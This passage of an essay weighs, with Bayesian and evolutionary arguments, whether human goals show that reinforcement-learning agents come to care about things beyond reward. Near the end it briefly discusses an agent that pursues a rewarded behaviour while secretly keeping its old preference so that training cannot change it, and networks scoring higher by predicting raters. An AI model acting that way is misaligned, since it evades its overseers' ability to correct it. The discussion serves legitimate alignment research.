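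The button didn't exist during the search, so the search couldn't select for resistance to it. The result suggests that selection for good performance doesn't automatically protect against shortcuts that never came up during selection, but it doesn't show that selection would fail against a shortcut that was there all along. It also doesn't show that the agents came to care about reward, since reinforcement could have made pressing the button a habit, as with the rats that pressed a lever for electric current.

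Human ancestors had no electrodes and few strong drugs. If they rarely met a way to get reward without doing something useful, there was little selection against wanting reward, which is a reason to estimate a low s. But raising children, like drugs and buttons, creates situations that separate the two motives, and this weakens the argument.

### Parents who want only pleasure

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson used parental care to argue that evolution would have given people some external goals. They considered three ways evolution could have produced good parents. The parents could care about their children's welfare for its own sake. They could care only about their own pleasure and pain, but feel good when their children do well and bad when their children do badly. Or they could have both kinds of motive.

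Sober and Wilson thought evolution could have produced any of these designs, and they saw no reason to expect direct care to use more energy than the pleasure-based design. But they expected direct care to be more reliable, which matters because a parent who fails to provide care may never have grandchildren. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, examined four arguments they gave for its greater reliability and found none convincing.

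The first is that a pleasure-seeking parent acts only when the belief that a child is in trouble causes distress, and this connection will sometimes fail. The second is that the feelings must also have the right strength. Seeing one's child do well has to be more pleasant than chocolate ice cream, which would take what Sober and Wilson call "tricky engineering". Stich answers both by comparing parental care with fear. Evolution gave us fear, a feeling that has to be much stronger for a tiger than for a stubbed toe, although it could have given us a direct desire to protect ourselves whenever we believe we are in danger. If selection could reliably connect beliefs about danger to feelings of the right strength, it could have done the same for beliefs about our children. Stich also credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with observing that direct care needs tuning too, because the desire to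 help the child has to be strong enough to outweigh the parent's other desires.

The third argument, that two motives are safer than one, has the same form as the second-cause model. If direct care and pleasure each lead a parent to help 90% of the time, independently, at least one of them will do so 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%, of the time. Stich replies that backup systems have drawbacks and that evolution often does without them. For example, people have only one heart. This is a fair reply to a general argument for backups. But in this example of parental care, the second motive has a large benefit, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1%, and Stich doesn't show that the drawbacks would be larger.

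He takes the fourth argument most seriously. A parent who helps a child in order to feel better must believe that helping will have this effect, and experience could undermine that belief. For example, a parent who spends three months caring for a baby that screams all night might conclude that looking after babies doesn't bring pleasure, or that the guilt of leaving would fade within a few weeks. If pleasure were all they wanted, they would leave. A parent who wants the baby to be well for its own sake doesn't need this belief, so no discovery about pleasure can remove the motive.

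Stich agrees that this would make ordinary pleasure-seeking a fragile basis for parental care. But he replies that minds also contain belief-like states that are very hard to change with evidence, and the parent's belief might be one of them. For example, people with completely mistaken ideas about the grammar of their language still speak it correctly, because their explicit beliefs don't affect the rules they use. Perhaps evolution gave parents a conviction, just as hard to change, that they will feel bad if they don't help their children. A pleasure-seeking parent with this conviction would be as reliable as one who cared directly. Stich doesn't claim that parents are like this, only that Sober and Wilson's argument can't rule it out.

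This is a convincing objection to their conclusion about ultimate motives, but it does much less to lower s, because R and X concern what agents choose when their goals conflict. Suppose Stich's parent is offered a pill that will make them blissfully certain that their child is safe, in exchange for leaving the child in danger. If the parent's knowledge of how the pill works overrides the conviction, the mechanism isn't very reliable. If the conviction holds, the parent refuses the pill and rescues the child, as a parent with an external goal would. The more firmly selection fixed the conviction, the harder it would be to tell the two parents apart by their behavior.

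Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that direct care would have been less available to evolution than pleasure-seeking. That may be reasonable in general, but s is the chance that selection would have secured external goals *if R is true and RL alone didn't produce them*. In that case, direct care might have been hard to produce, and selection can't favour a design that never appears. Another limit is that their argument is about children. It may extend to other relatives, but it doesn't explain why people care about strangers or endangered frogs.

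### Dying for one's children

Hebbar asked about self-sacrifice in situations where dying for one's children would increase a parent's fitness. Such situations exist because children carry their parents' genes. A parent who dies rescuing several children may leave more descendants than one who survives but loses them, especially if the parent is too old to have more children.

The best case against Turner's reward-seeker is a parent who dies saving a child. The reward-seeker is so fit in ordinary life because it gets the reward by doing the rewarded act, but a parent who dies gets no reward from having saved the child.

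Turner conceded the point but suggested two ways a reward-seeker might still make the sacrifice. The person might have learned that high status brings reward and that dying for one's child brings high status. Or the person might have learned a separate drive to keep the child safe. He thought both explanations were contorted. Accepting the second also comes close to giving up the hypothesis, because a drive to keep the child safe that persists when no reward can follow is very nearly an external goal.

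A third explanation is that the parent can't face a lifetime of grief. This would explain some sacrifices even if people cared only about feelings. But it requires the expected grief to outweigh everything good in the rest of the parent's life, and most bereaved parents go on living.

Such choices could have shaped human motives even if they are rare. Suppose that people who care directly about their children leave 0.5% more descendants on average, because caring about feelings isn't enough in rare emergencies and on some other occasions. The odds that a randomly chosen person has the trait then grow by a factor of 1.005 each generation. To go from 1% of the population to 99%, the odds have to grow from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 1,840 generations, or 46,000 years at 25 years per generation. The 0.5% is an assumption, and this rough calculation ignores chance and the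 details of inheritance, but it shows that a small advantage can be enough when the trait is already present in the population.

The effect of Turner's one-bit concession to Hebbar depends on how much selection matters. In the earlier illustration, the concession lowered the highest possible ratio from 5 to about 3.8. Suppose instead that selection is nearly decisive, so that P(E|R) is 0.9 if selection favours external goals and 0.05 if it doesn't. Turner's overall estimate of 0.2 then implies a probability of about 18% (odds of 3 to 14) that selection favours external goals, since 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.05 ≈ 0.2.

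One bit doubles these odds to 6 to 14, or 30%. P(E|R) becomes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.31. If P(E|X) is 0.9, the likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 3. That is a substantial reduction for a single question in a comment thread, but Turner's estimate is still far from Christiano's. To reach a P(E|R) of 0.8 on the same assumptions, Turner would have to raise the odds that selection favours external goals to 7.5 to 1. That is 35 times his original odds, a change of slightly more than five bits.

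The example of self-sacrifice has two uses that are easy to confuse. Hebbar used it as an argument about fitness, which makes E more probable under R and so weakens E as evidence for X. The fact that some parents die for their children is also part of what we observe about human goals, so it belongs in E. Anyone who counts this fact as a reason to believe X also has to allow for its effect on s.

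### How high s is likely to be

Turner's remaining reason for a low s is that evolution is path-dependent, meaning what it can produce next depends on what it has already produced. If RL agents usually care about reward, he sees no clear series of small improvements that would lead evolution away from that. He therefore expects humans to be fairly typical RL agents in this respect, apart from whatever extra circuits evolution added.

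Spurrett's account of how preferences evolved gives Turner's worry some support and makes it more concrete. An animal can't walk and scratch with the same leg at once, so it needs a way to choose between actions. Spurrett argues that simple RL can rank actions by their expected value without any stored representation of the world. He thinks it plausible that RL in brains began as an extension of the circuits that select which movement a muscle is used for. If so, RL was already at work in animals that couldn't represent an absent child, and concern for such a child would have had to develop later, on top of a system that evolved for something else. Spurrett presents this only as a possible history, and later additions can change a system a great deal.

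Path dependence would be a stronger objection if selection had to replace reward-seeking altogether. But E requires only that humans care about many things in the world, which they can do while also wanting reward. Adding a motive to an animal that already has several is a smaller change than rebuilding its motivation, and the salt experiment suggests that evolution has made changes of this general kind. The parents in Sober and Wilson's third design, who want pleasure and also care directly about their children, would satisfy at least part of E.

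Brains' use of RL is another reason to raise s, since it suggests that evolution could keep any reward-seeking under control.

These arguments don't justify a value of s near 0 or near 1. Parental emergencies and the needs of sick friends created some selection pressure for external goals, and evolution had a very long time to act on it. But well-matched rewards would have made pure reward-seekers almost as fit on most days, and nobody knows how easily evolution could have produced anything else if R is true. A value around 0.5 seems reasonable, though 0.25 or 0.75 would be hard to refute. With the values of a used in the table, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3 when s is 0.25, 1.6 when it is 0.5, and 1.2 when it is 0.75.

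The value of s should be lower for the more specific observation that external goals usually prevail over reward in humans. Natural selection could have produced some concern for children much more easily than it could have made such concerns prevail most of the time.

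## Weighing a fact that was already known, and common errors

If selection had an even chance of securing external goals, E favours X by a ratio of 1.58. A person who gave X and R even odds and learned E today would become 61% confident of X. But everyone in the exchange had known since childhood that people learn from rewards and love their families. Turner claimed that there had been a "missed update" towards X, and that it didn't matter whether people already knew that humans learn within their lifetimes. It isn't obvious how a fact someone has always known could still change their mind.

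### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (not Ngo's essay of nearly the same name), made this puzzle famous with an example from astronomy. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and faster than Newton's theory predicts. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the discrepancy in the mid-1800s. By 1915 astronomers put it at 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein found that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, gave 43. He wrote that the discovery gave him heart palpitations, and other physicists found the argument very powerful.

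Bayes' theorem seems unable to explain why. Call the discrepancy M and the theory T. Astronomers were already certain of M, so P(M) was 1. If M is certain, it is also certain on the assumption that T is true, so P(M|T) was 1 as well. Then

P(T|M) = P(T) × P(M|T) / P(M) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

and M can't raise the probability of T at all. Allowing for a little doubt about M hardly helps. If P(M) is 0.99 and T implies M, a theory that starts at 10% rises only to 10.1%.

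The same reasoning would settle the dispute about human goals. We are certain of E, so P(E|X) and P(E|R) would both be 1, and so would the likelihood ratio. Christiano's limit of 1.25 and Turner's limit of 5 would both be wrong.

Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, follows the philosopher Ellery Eells in separating two questions. The first is whether M supports general relativity, which we can still sensibly ask a century later. The second is why Einstein was right to become more confident in 1915, when he had learned nothing new about Mercury. The question of how large the likelihood ratio for E is resembles the first. Turner's missed update resembles the second, because it concerns whether people should change their minds now, as Einstein did.

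### Imagining that we didn't know

To work out whether a coin is biased after seeing it land heads, people use the probability that heads had before the toss, not the probability of 1 that it has once they've seen the result. In 1984 the philosopher Colin Howson proposed treating all old evidence this way, by asking how much your odds would change if you didn't know the fact and then learned it.

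Glymour had already doubted that this would work outside simple cases. You learn the result of a coin toss at a definite moment, but confidence in Mercury's discrepancy grew over decades, so it's unclear which date a physicist should go back to. Simon Newcomb recalculated the discrepancy around 1890 and got a substantially larger value than Le Verrier. Both had used an approximation that might have caused the whole discrepancy, and it was 1912 before Eric Doolittle got nearly the same value as Newcomb without it. Glymour also showed that lowering the probability of M while leaving other beliefs alone can make a person's probabilities inconsistent.

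Human goals are even harder to forget than the facts about Mercury. To forget E, you would also have to forget everything that reflects it, including your parents' affection, most novels and life insurance. You might even lose the idea of a goal. The best substitute is probably to imagine an alien biologist who understands natural selection and how human brains learn, but doesn't know what humans want. P(E|R) is then the probability this biologist would give to E, assuming R is true. Two people can still disagree about P(E|R) because they disagree about what else the biologist knows.

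Howson later abandoned his own proposal. *Putting on the Garber Style* (Howson 2017) argued that if probabilities are a person's actual degrees of belief, that person can't coherently give M a probability below 1 while being sure of it. Howson turned to a version of Bayesianism in which P(M|T) measures how strongly T and the relevant background knowledge support M, whatever anyone believes about M. General relativity implies M, so P(M|T) is 1 for that theory. The older theory of gravity, together with the known measurement errors, makes M extremely improbable. The likelihood ratio is therefore enormous, even after everyone has learned M.

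This answer works well for Mercury because the older theory makes a numerical prediction. R makes no prediction about humans until someone adds an opinion about how much natural selection could do. Howson's approach explains why the ratio for E needn't be 1, but it can't determine whether P(E|R) is 0.2 or 0.8.

### Treating the explanation as the new fact

In 1915 Einstein learned that his theory implied M. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, proposed that this discovery, and not M itself, raised the theory's probability. Ordinary probability theory can't represent such a discovery, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner would have known from the start what the theory implied. Garber found a way to represent people who are uncertain about such implications. Sprenger objects that Garber showed only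 that the discovery can raise a theory's probability, not when it should.

Sprenger's own answer combines Garber's idea with Howson's earlier one. He imagines a scientist who understands the theory but doesn't know all the observations, and he sets out conditions under which discovering that the theory explains a fact must support the theory. One condition is that if the theory is false, learning that it would have explained the fact doesn't change the fact's probability. If you know that Steven has cancelled his ski trip, hearing that he would have bought a winter jacket for it doesn't change how likely you should think he is to buy one anyway.

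Some made-up numbers show how the discovery can matter. Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of being true and, whether or not it is true, a 20% chance of accounting for some puzzling fact. The fact is certain if the theory is true and accounts for it, and has a probability of 5% otherwise. If the theory is true, the probability of the fact is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.24. Taking the fact into account therefore multiplies the theory's odds by 0.24 / 0.05, or 4.8, which raises its probability from 10% to 35%. If someone then proves that the theory accounts for the fact, the multiplier becomes 1 / 0.05, or 20, so the proof alone raises the theory's probability from 35% to 69%.

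Pregel (2023) objects in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"* that this changes the question. Einstein already knew M when he had his insight, so an account that artificially removes M from the scientist's beliefs doesn't explain why his confidence rose. Howson makes a more basic objection to Garber, which is that physicists have always said Mercury's orbit supports general relativity, not that a piece of mathematics does. Discovering the implication may have caused Einstein's confidence, but a drug could also cause confidence in a theory without being evidence for it. Easwaran points out in *Bayesianism II* that today's physicists know both M and the implication, so neither can raise the theory's probability now, yet they still regard M as evidence.

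Garber's approach still describes the forum exchange fairly well. Turner pointed out a connection between an already familiar fact about humans and a hypothesis about RL. Christiano then pointed out a connection between the same fact and natural selection.

Some recent versions of Garber's approach take rival explanations into account. According to Howson's summary, *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Hartmann and Fitelson, 2015) considers both whether a hypothesis explains the fact satisfactorily and whether its nearest competitor does. *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann, 2019) proposes that old evidence supports a hypothesis when we become more confident that the hypothesis is the *only* way to explain the evidence. On that view, Turner's comment could raise the probability of X for a reader who hadn't thought about humans, and Christiano's reply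 would then reverse much of that increase.

The two approaches are most useful together. We can use Howson's biologist to find the size of the ratio and Garber's discovery to identify who should change their mind. Turner was right that people can miss an update from a fact they have always known, because they may not have thought about what it implies. But only people who missed the update should make it now.

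### Counting the fact once

Two readers of the exchange might both give X and R even odds. One has thought only about learning algorithms, not humans. This reader hasn't used E yet, so the ratio of 1.58 should raise their probability of X to 61%. The other used to give X a probability of 39%, then moved up to 50% after reflecting on how much people love their children. This reader has already used E, so multiplying by 1.58 again would count it twice and wrongly take them to 61%.

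Most people can't remember so clearly where their odds came from. A partial remedy is to write down the reasons for the prior odds and cross out any that depend on what humans are like. If the odds would change without those reasons, they already include some of E. People who have read about RL are especially likely to have this problem, because writers often explain it with human examples. Turner's essay, for instance, explains credit assignment with a person eating pizza. A reader who came to believe X partly because that example seemed right has already used some of the evidence from humans.

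A hypothesis can also have the fact built into it. Sprenger notes that if someone adjusts a theory until it fits a known fact, the fit is no surprise and adds no support. If a person arrived at X by generalizing from humans to all RL agents, X is guaranteed to agree with human goals. This doesn't change the likelihood ratio, but the person has probably already given X a higher prior because it fits humans. Someone who reached X by studying how policy-gradient methods work, without thinking about people, can use E in full.

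### Looking at only one hypothesis

"People care about their children, which is just what X predicts" is a comment about P(E|X). It says nothing about P(E|R).

Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo studied this mistake in *Pseudodiagnosticity* (1979). They asked people to imagine finding an old pot under the sea and having to work out which of two islands it came from. The participants knew the pot's features and could ask what percentage of each island's pots had a given feature. To compare the islands, they needed the figure for the same feature on both. Instead, they tended to ask about several features of the pots from the island they already favoured. Learning that 80% of that island's pots have a curved handle is useless without the figure for the other island. If that figure is 20%, the handle favours the first island by 4 to 1, but if it is 90%, the handle slightly favours the other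 island.

Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan used a simpler version in 1993. Your sister's car is either model X or model Y. It does more than 25 miles per gallon and has had no serious mechanical trouble. You know that 65% of model X cars do more than 25 miles per gallon, and you may ask for one more figure. Only the percentage of model Y cars that do more than 25 miles per gallon would let you calculate a likelihood ratio. About 28% of participants asked for it, while nearly 60% asked what percentage of model X cars had had no serious mechanical trouble.

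The remedy is to estimate the probability of the observation under the disfavoured hypothesis first, before focusing on the favoured one. Writing out the whole fraction also helps, although Christiano did this and still attached his 80% to the wrong hypothesis.

An extreme form of the mistake is to count every possible outcome as support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A child says that their father has abused them, and a forensic psychiatrist takes this as evidence of guilt. If the child had not reported abuse, the psychiatrist might have taken that as evidence of guilt too, reasoning that violence had frightened the child into denial. A report and the absence of one can't both raise the probability of guilt, because that would violate the conservation of expected evidence.

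Supporters of X could easily make the mistake of counting every result in its favour. They might say that people caring for their children supports X, and that rats starving while pressing a lever for electric current supports it too, because the rats may have come to want the lever, which is an external thing. That explanation of the rats may be correct, but someone who would explain every result this way isn't testing X. They should say in advance which behaviour would lower their confidence.

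### Treating weak evidence as none, or as evidence against

Christiano wrote that human goals were highly probable anyway and so weren't "significant" evidence. A hasty reader could take him to mean they weren't evidence at all.

A well-known puzzle about ravens illustrates the difference. Suppose you want to know whether all ravens are black, and you pick a random object that isn't black and find that it's an apple. If some ravens weren't black, you might have picked one of those, so the apple is evidence that all ravens are black. But if there are a million objects that aren't black, and at most ten of them would be ravens, the ratio is at most 1 / 0.99999, or about 1.00001. Picking a raven at random and finding it black is better evidence. If a tenth of ravens would otherwise have been some other colour, the ratio is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. We can ignore the apple for most purposes, but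 we shouldn't confuse a ratio close to 1 with a ratio of 1, because weak evidence can add up. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.25, would together multiply the odds by more than 9.

People also sometimes treat weak support as if it counted against a hypothesis. In *When good evidence goes bad* (2011), Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman asked people to predict the results of public policies. One question was whether at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some participants also read that the Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit to buyers of such cars. Across the policies, participants who read about a small measure like this rated the outcome less likely than participants who didn't, although people judged the measures helpful when asked directly. In another experiment, weak supporting evidence made people less willing to bet on the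 result of the 2010 congressional elections.

Fernbach and colleagues think people focus on the weak cause they have been told about and neglect the others, such as rising petrol prices. An argument about RL could have the same effect. Someone who is 60% confident of X reads that human goals are "incredibly weak evidence" for it, focuses on how weak the evidence is, and ends up at 50%. If the likelihood ratio is 1.1, their confidence should have risen to 62%. Starting from the old odds and multiplying by the ratio avoids this error, because a ratio above 1 can't lower the odds.

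Losing confidence after reading weak support for a claim is reasonable in two situations. The first is when a supporter has searched hard and found only a weak argument, which gives you a reason to think there isn't a better one. Fernbach and colleagues tested whether participants were reasoning this way and concluded that this didn't explain their results. The second is when you had already counted the evidence and given it too much weight. If you had moved from 50% to 83% on X by giving E a likelihood ratio of 5, and Christiano persuades you that the ratio is only 1.25, you should fall to 56%. The drop corrects your earlier update and doesn't mean that E is evidence against X.

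### Judging likelihoods after the outcome

Anyone who estimates P(E|R) has to imagine not knowing what humans are like, and psychologists have found that people are bad at this kind of task. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how probable four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory about 34% on average, while those who were told that the British had won gave it about 57%. The effect persisted when Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome.

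Hindsight probably makes E look like weaker evidence for X than it is. It can't raise estimates of P(E|X) much, because they are already high, but it can raise estimates of P(E|R) a lot. If P(E|X) is 0.95, and knowing the outcome raises someone's estimate of P(E|R) from 0.34 to 0.57, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.8 to 1.7. Nobody has measured this effect for human goals, and advocates of X are tempted to set P(E|R) too low. Still, hindsight is a reason to be somewhat suspicious when an explanation based on natural selection makes human goals seem inevitable.

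Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Slovic and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that having people explain how the opposite result could have happened helps. For E, that means describing in some detail how evolution might have produced humans who raised children, hunted and made friends only for the reward, as Turner's story about the reward-seeking ancestor does. If such a story is easy to tell, P(E|R) should come down.

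### Scoring evidence against every hypothesis

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, developed a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from looking at only one hypothesis (*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 1999). Analysts make a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. They work row by row, so they compare all the hypotheses on one item before moving to the next. They then give little weight to items that fit every hypothesis, and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Heuer compares an item that fits every hypothesis to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have.

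The table helps prevent pseudodiagnosticity, but simple marks can encourage people to treat weak evidence as no evidence. If P(E|X) is 0.95 and P(E|R) is 0.60, an analyst would mark E as consistent with both X and R and set it aside, ignoring a likelihood ratio of 1.58. Heuer allowed for this by suggesting that analysts could enter the likelihoods in each row, meaning the probability of seeing the evidence if each hypothesis were true.

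Intelligence agencies taught the method for years with little evidence that it worked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested it in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019). They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not, and gave them a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The analysts taught the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured hypothesis was mixed, and the method may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent and less accurate.

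With only 50 analysts and one problem, the experiment can't show that the method never helps. It also tested a whole procedure as people used it, so it doesn't show whether the simple habit of estimating P(E|R) alongside P(E|X) would do better. But it does show that a table doesn't supply good likelihoods. The table accepts whatever number an analyst enters under R, whether 0.9 from one who thinks selection would almost certainly have produced caring humans or 0.2 from one who agrees with Turner.

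## Carrying the result over to artificial networks and adding further cases

Ngo, Christiano and Turner discussed humans because they wanted to know what artificial neural networks will care about. X concerns RL agents in general, so a conclusion about networks requires another inference. Christiano thought that little of the evidence would carry over. He wrote that E should change his odds by less than 10% on a prediction about how networks trained by RL will behave, or on Ngo's claim that reward is a hard concept to learn.

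The same thing happens in medicine. Suppose a man in the town from the earlier example tests positive, which multiplies his odds of having the disease by 10. If the disease runs in families, the result should also raise his brother's odds, but by less, because one brother can be ill while the other is healthy.

### A formula for the extra step

Let T be the claim that networks trained by RL mostly acquire external goals, and let L be the likelihood ratio for X over R. Let a be the probability of X if T is true, and b the probability of X if T is false. (This a has nothing to do with the a used for natural selection.) Assume that either X or R is true, and that E bears on T only through them, so that once we knew which was true, human goals would tell us nothing more about networks. Then

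P(E|T) = a × P(E|X) + (1 − a) × P(E|R)

P(E|not T) = b × P(E|X) + (1 − b) × P(E|R)

Dividing the first line by the second, and then dividing top and bottom by P(E|R), gives the likelihood ratio for T:

P(E|T) / P(E|not T) = (aL + 1 − a) / (bL + 1 − b)

Suppose 30% of people with an ill brother are ill themselves, compared with 0.7% of people with a healthy brother. The ratio is then (3 + 0.7) / (0.07 + 0.993), so the positive test multiplies the brother's odds of being ill by about 3.5 instead of 10.

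If L is greater than 1 and a is greater than b, the ratio is greater than 1 and at most L. The top of the fraction exceeds the bottom by (a − b)(L − 1), which is positive, so the ratio is greater than 1. L times the bottom exceeds the top by (L − 1)(bL + 1 − a), which is also positive unless a is 1 and b is 0, so otherwise the ratio is less than L. When a is 1 and b is 0, X and T always go together and the ratio equals L.

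The table shows the ratio for T with some illustrative values. The values of L are Christiano's limit, the ratio when selection has an even chance of securing external goals, and the ratio when selection makes no difference.

| | L = 1.25 | L = 1.58 | L = 4.5 | X proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 3.07 | 9 |
| a = 0.7, b = 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.68 | 2.33 |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.29 | 1.5 |

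With a at 0.7 and b at 0.3, Christiano's limit of 1.25 on L becomes a limit of 1.09 for T, which fits his "less than 10%". He gave no values for a and b, so this shows only that his two figures are compatible. Someone who starts at even odds on T would end up at 52% if L is 1.25, and at 63% if L is 4.5.

The last column shows a/b, the upper limit on the ratio for T no matter how large L is. Even a proof of X would only raise a person's confidence in T from 50% to 70%, given the middle values.

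The figures 0.7 and 0.3 could come from averaging two equally likely cases. In the first, networks are typical RL agents, and X is 90% likely if T is true and 10% likely if it is false. In the second, networks are so unusual that their goals are no evidence about other agents, and X is 50% likely either way.

### When support carries through

If A supports B and B supports C, it doesn't follow that A supports C. Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* gives an example with a deck of cards. Learning that a card is a heart makes it certain that the card is red, and learning that a card is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that a card is a heart rules out that it is a diamond.

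Tomoji Shogenji's *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) gives a condition that prevents this. The intermediate claim must screen off the evidence, meaning that once you know whether the intermediate claim is true, the evidence doesn't further change the probability of the conclusion. The cards violate this condition because it still matters whether a card is a heart once you know it is red. The formula for T relies on the same condition, with X as the intermediate claim.

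Under screening off, support also gets weaker at each step. Roche and Shogenji (2014), in *Dwindling Confirmation*, proved this for the thirteen main measures of support that philosophers have proposed, provided that no claim in the chain logically implies the next or follows from it. In one of their examples, Smith's statement that a miracle occurred supports the existence of God less than it supports the miracle, and Jones's report of Smith's statement supports both even less.

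The theorem doesn't determine how much support is lost, and the possible loss depends on how we measure support. If we measure it by how many times more probable a claim becomes, two links can each score about 100,000 while the whole chain scores about 1.01. If we measure it by the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, we can multiply the links' scores to get the chain's. Suppose that X and T both start at 50% and L is 4.5. E raises X to 82%, which removes 64% of the doubt about X. Knowing that X was true would raise T to 70%, which removes 40% of the doubt about T. E therefore removes 0.64 × 0.40, or about 25%, of the doubt about T, raising T to 63%.

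Roche shows that evidence for an intermediate claim still supports the conclusion if it also favours the conclusion directly. Suppose the Dalai Lama tells you, in Hindi, that he lives in India. Living in India makes it more likely that he speaks Hindi, but you have also just heard him speak it. His words are therefore better evidence that he speaks Hindi than that he lives in India, so support needn't weaken between the intermediate claim and the conclusion in such cases.

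Human goals may be directly connected to networks in this way. Developers usually train language models on a great deal of human writing before applying RL. If humans had cared only about reward, their writing would probably have reflected it, and models trained on it might have been more inclined to seek reward. E could therefore support T without involving X, and the formula would understate the total support. But this extra support wouldn't help Ngo's argument, because it depends on what networks copy from people rather than on what RL does.

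### Whether a brain has to be "pure" RL

Christiano also raised his objection to the human example in the comments below Turner's 2022 essay. He wrote that humans don't appear to be purely RL agents, and that other processes in their brains greatly affect which goals they pursue.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that resemble brains, replied that he didn't know what "pure" meant. A model-based RL agent, for example, plans with a model of the world. Its program might contain one part that improves the model by learning to predict observations, another that calculates the reward, and others that set up the network and move information around. Byrnes would still call the whole thing an RL agent, even though much of the program isn't RL. He thinks the brain works roughly like this, but calls the idea a conjecture. He also accepted that the genome specifies some circuits in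 detail, such as those that regulate the heartbeat, since a baby that had to learn to regulate its heartbeat would die.

Byrnes is right, as Turner was in his reply to Christiano, that we shouldn't judge the comparison by whether the brain is purely a reinforcement learner. A circuit that controls the heartbeat makes the brain less pure in this sense, but it has no obvious effect on whether an animal cares about reward. Learning by prediction probably affects people's goals, but many artificial networks also learn by prediction, so this hardly weakens the comparison.

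Inborn circuits that create particular goals are a more serious problem. Christiano's examples were the desire for one's children to succeed and the fear of death, which he thought did not fit well with the theory that all human desires come from RL on an inborn reward. If he is right, some of the most convincing examples of external goals are weak evidence about RL. But such circuits are a second cause of E, so they have already lowered L, and also using them to bring a and b closer together would count them twice.

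The values of a and b should instead depend on whether RL works differently in networks. Byrnes described one way it might, which bears on Turner's argument that an agent with external goals will avoid becoming one that cares about reward. Similarly, many people never try cocaine because they foresee that addiction would replace their goals.

Another commenter questioned this with an example. Suppose an agent likes getting raspberries but knows that it will receive a large reward for getting blueberries. It might avoid blueberries so that it doesn't come to want them. Or it might get them while secretly still preferring raspberries, so that training doesn't change that preference.

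Byrnes answered that this depends on the algorithm. If learning happens continually and strengthens whatever the agent was just trying to do, as he thinks it does in brains, the agent should avoid blueberries. If training waits until the end of an episode and favours whatever strategy scored highly, the agent should get them. He compared the second kind of training to evolution. So the caution that protects people's goals might lead some networks to pursue reward, at least as a means.

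Christiano pointed to another difference, in the rewards. Developers train some networks on people's ratings of their answers. Such a network can almost always score slightly higher by predicting which answer the rater will prefer than by doing the task well. The reward would then differ slightly from the task throughout training, not just in a few unusual situations that an agent could avoid. Byrnes replied that a slightly higher reward doesn't guarantee that training will select a strategy. Training often includes regularization, such as a penalty on complicated solutions, which could favour a strategy that gets slightly less reward.

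This shows how X could be true of most RL agents and T false, though it doesn't show that networks will seek reward. This is a reason to doubt values as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1. Values as close as 0.6 and 0.4 would be reasonable for someone who thinks the algorithm matters a great deal.

### What a cold gas can reveal about black holes

Physicists have argued about a similar step. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off faint thermal radiation, but nobody has detected it. In 1981 William Unruh showed that nearly the same mathematics applies to sound in a fluid. If the fluid flows inwards faster than sound travels, sound can't escape, much as light can't escape from a black hole. Jeff Steinhauer built a system like this from an extremely cold gas and reported in 2016 that he had observed the equivalent radiation, made of sound. He called this experimental confirmation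 of Hawking's prediction, while the physicist Daniel Harlow called it "an amusing feat of engineering".

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2018), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, worked out when the gas could be evidence about black holes. Both predictions ignore physics at very small scales, although the calculations include waves short enough for this physics to matter. Physicists have arguments that the radiation doesn't depend on such details in either system. If they are right, seeing the radiation in the gas makes the shared assumption more probable, which makes the prediction for black holes more probable. The inference works only if the shared assumption is uncertain beforehand and, if true, would make the prediction for black holes more probable. X has the same role in the step from humans to networks, and E supports T only if a is greater than b.

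Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich objected in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2021) that this begs the question. They argue that applying the result to black holes requires assuming that the physicists' model describes black holes adequately, which is what the experiment was supposed to support.

Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, developed the objection by looking at how astronomers handle assumptions. When astronomers first detected gravitational waves from colliding black holes, they knew little about how fast such black holes usually spin, so they started from deliberately uninformative assumptions. Once they had detected more collisions, they could base their assumptions on statistics instead. Data from one 2017 collision had seemed to rule out a net spin of zero along the axis of the orbit, but under the new assumptions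 zero was possible. Linnemann and Wüthrich conclude that when a result depends heavily on an assumption, scientists treat the result as a reason to investigate further, rather than as confirmation, until they have good grounds for the assumption.

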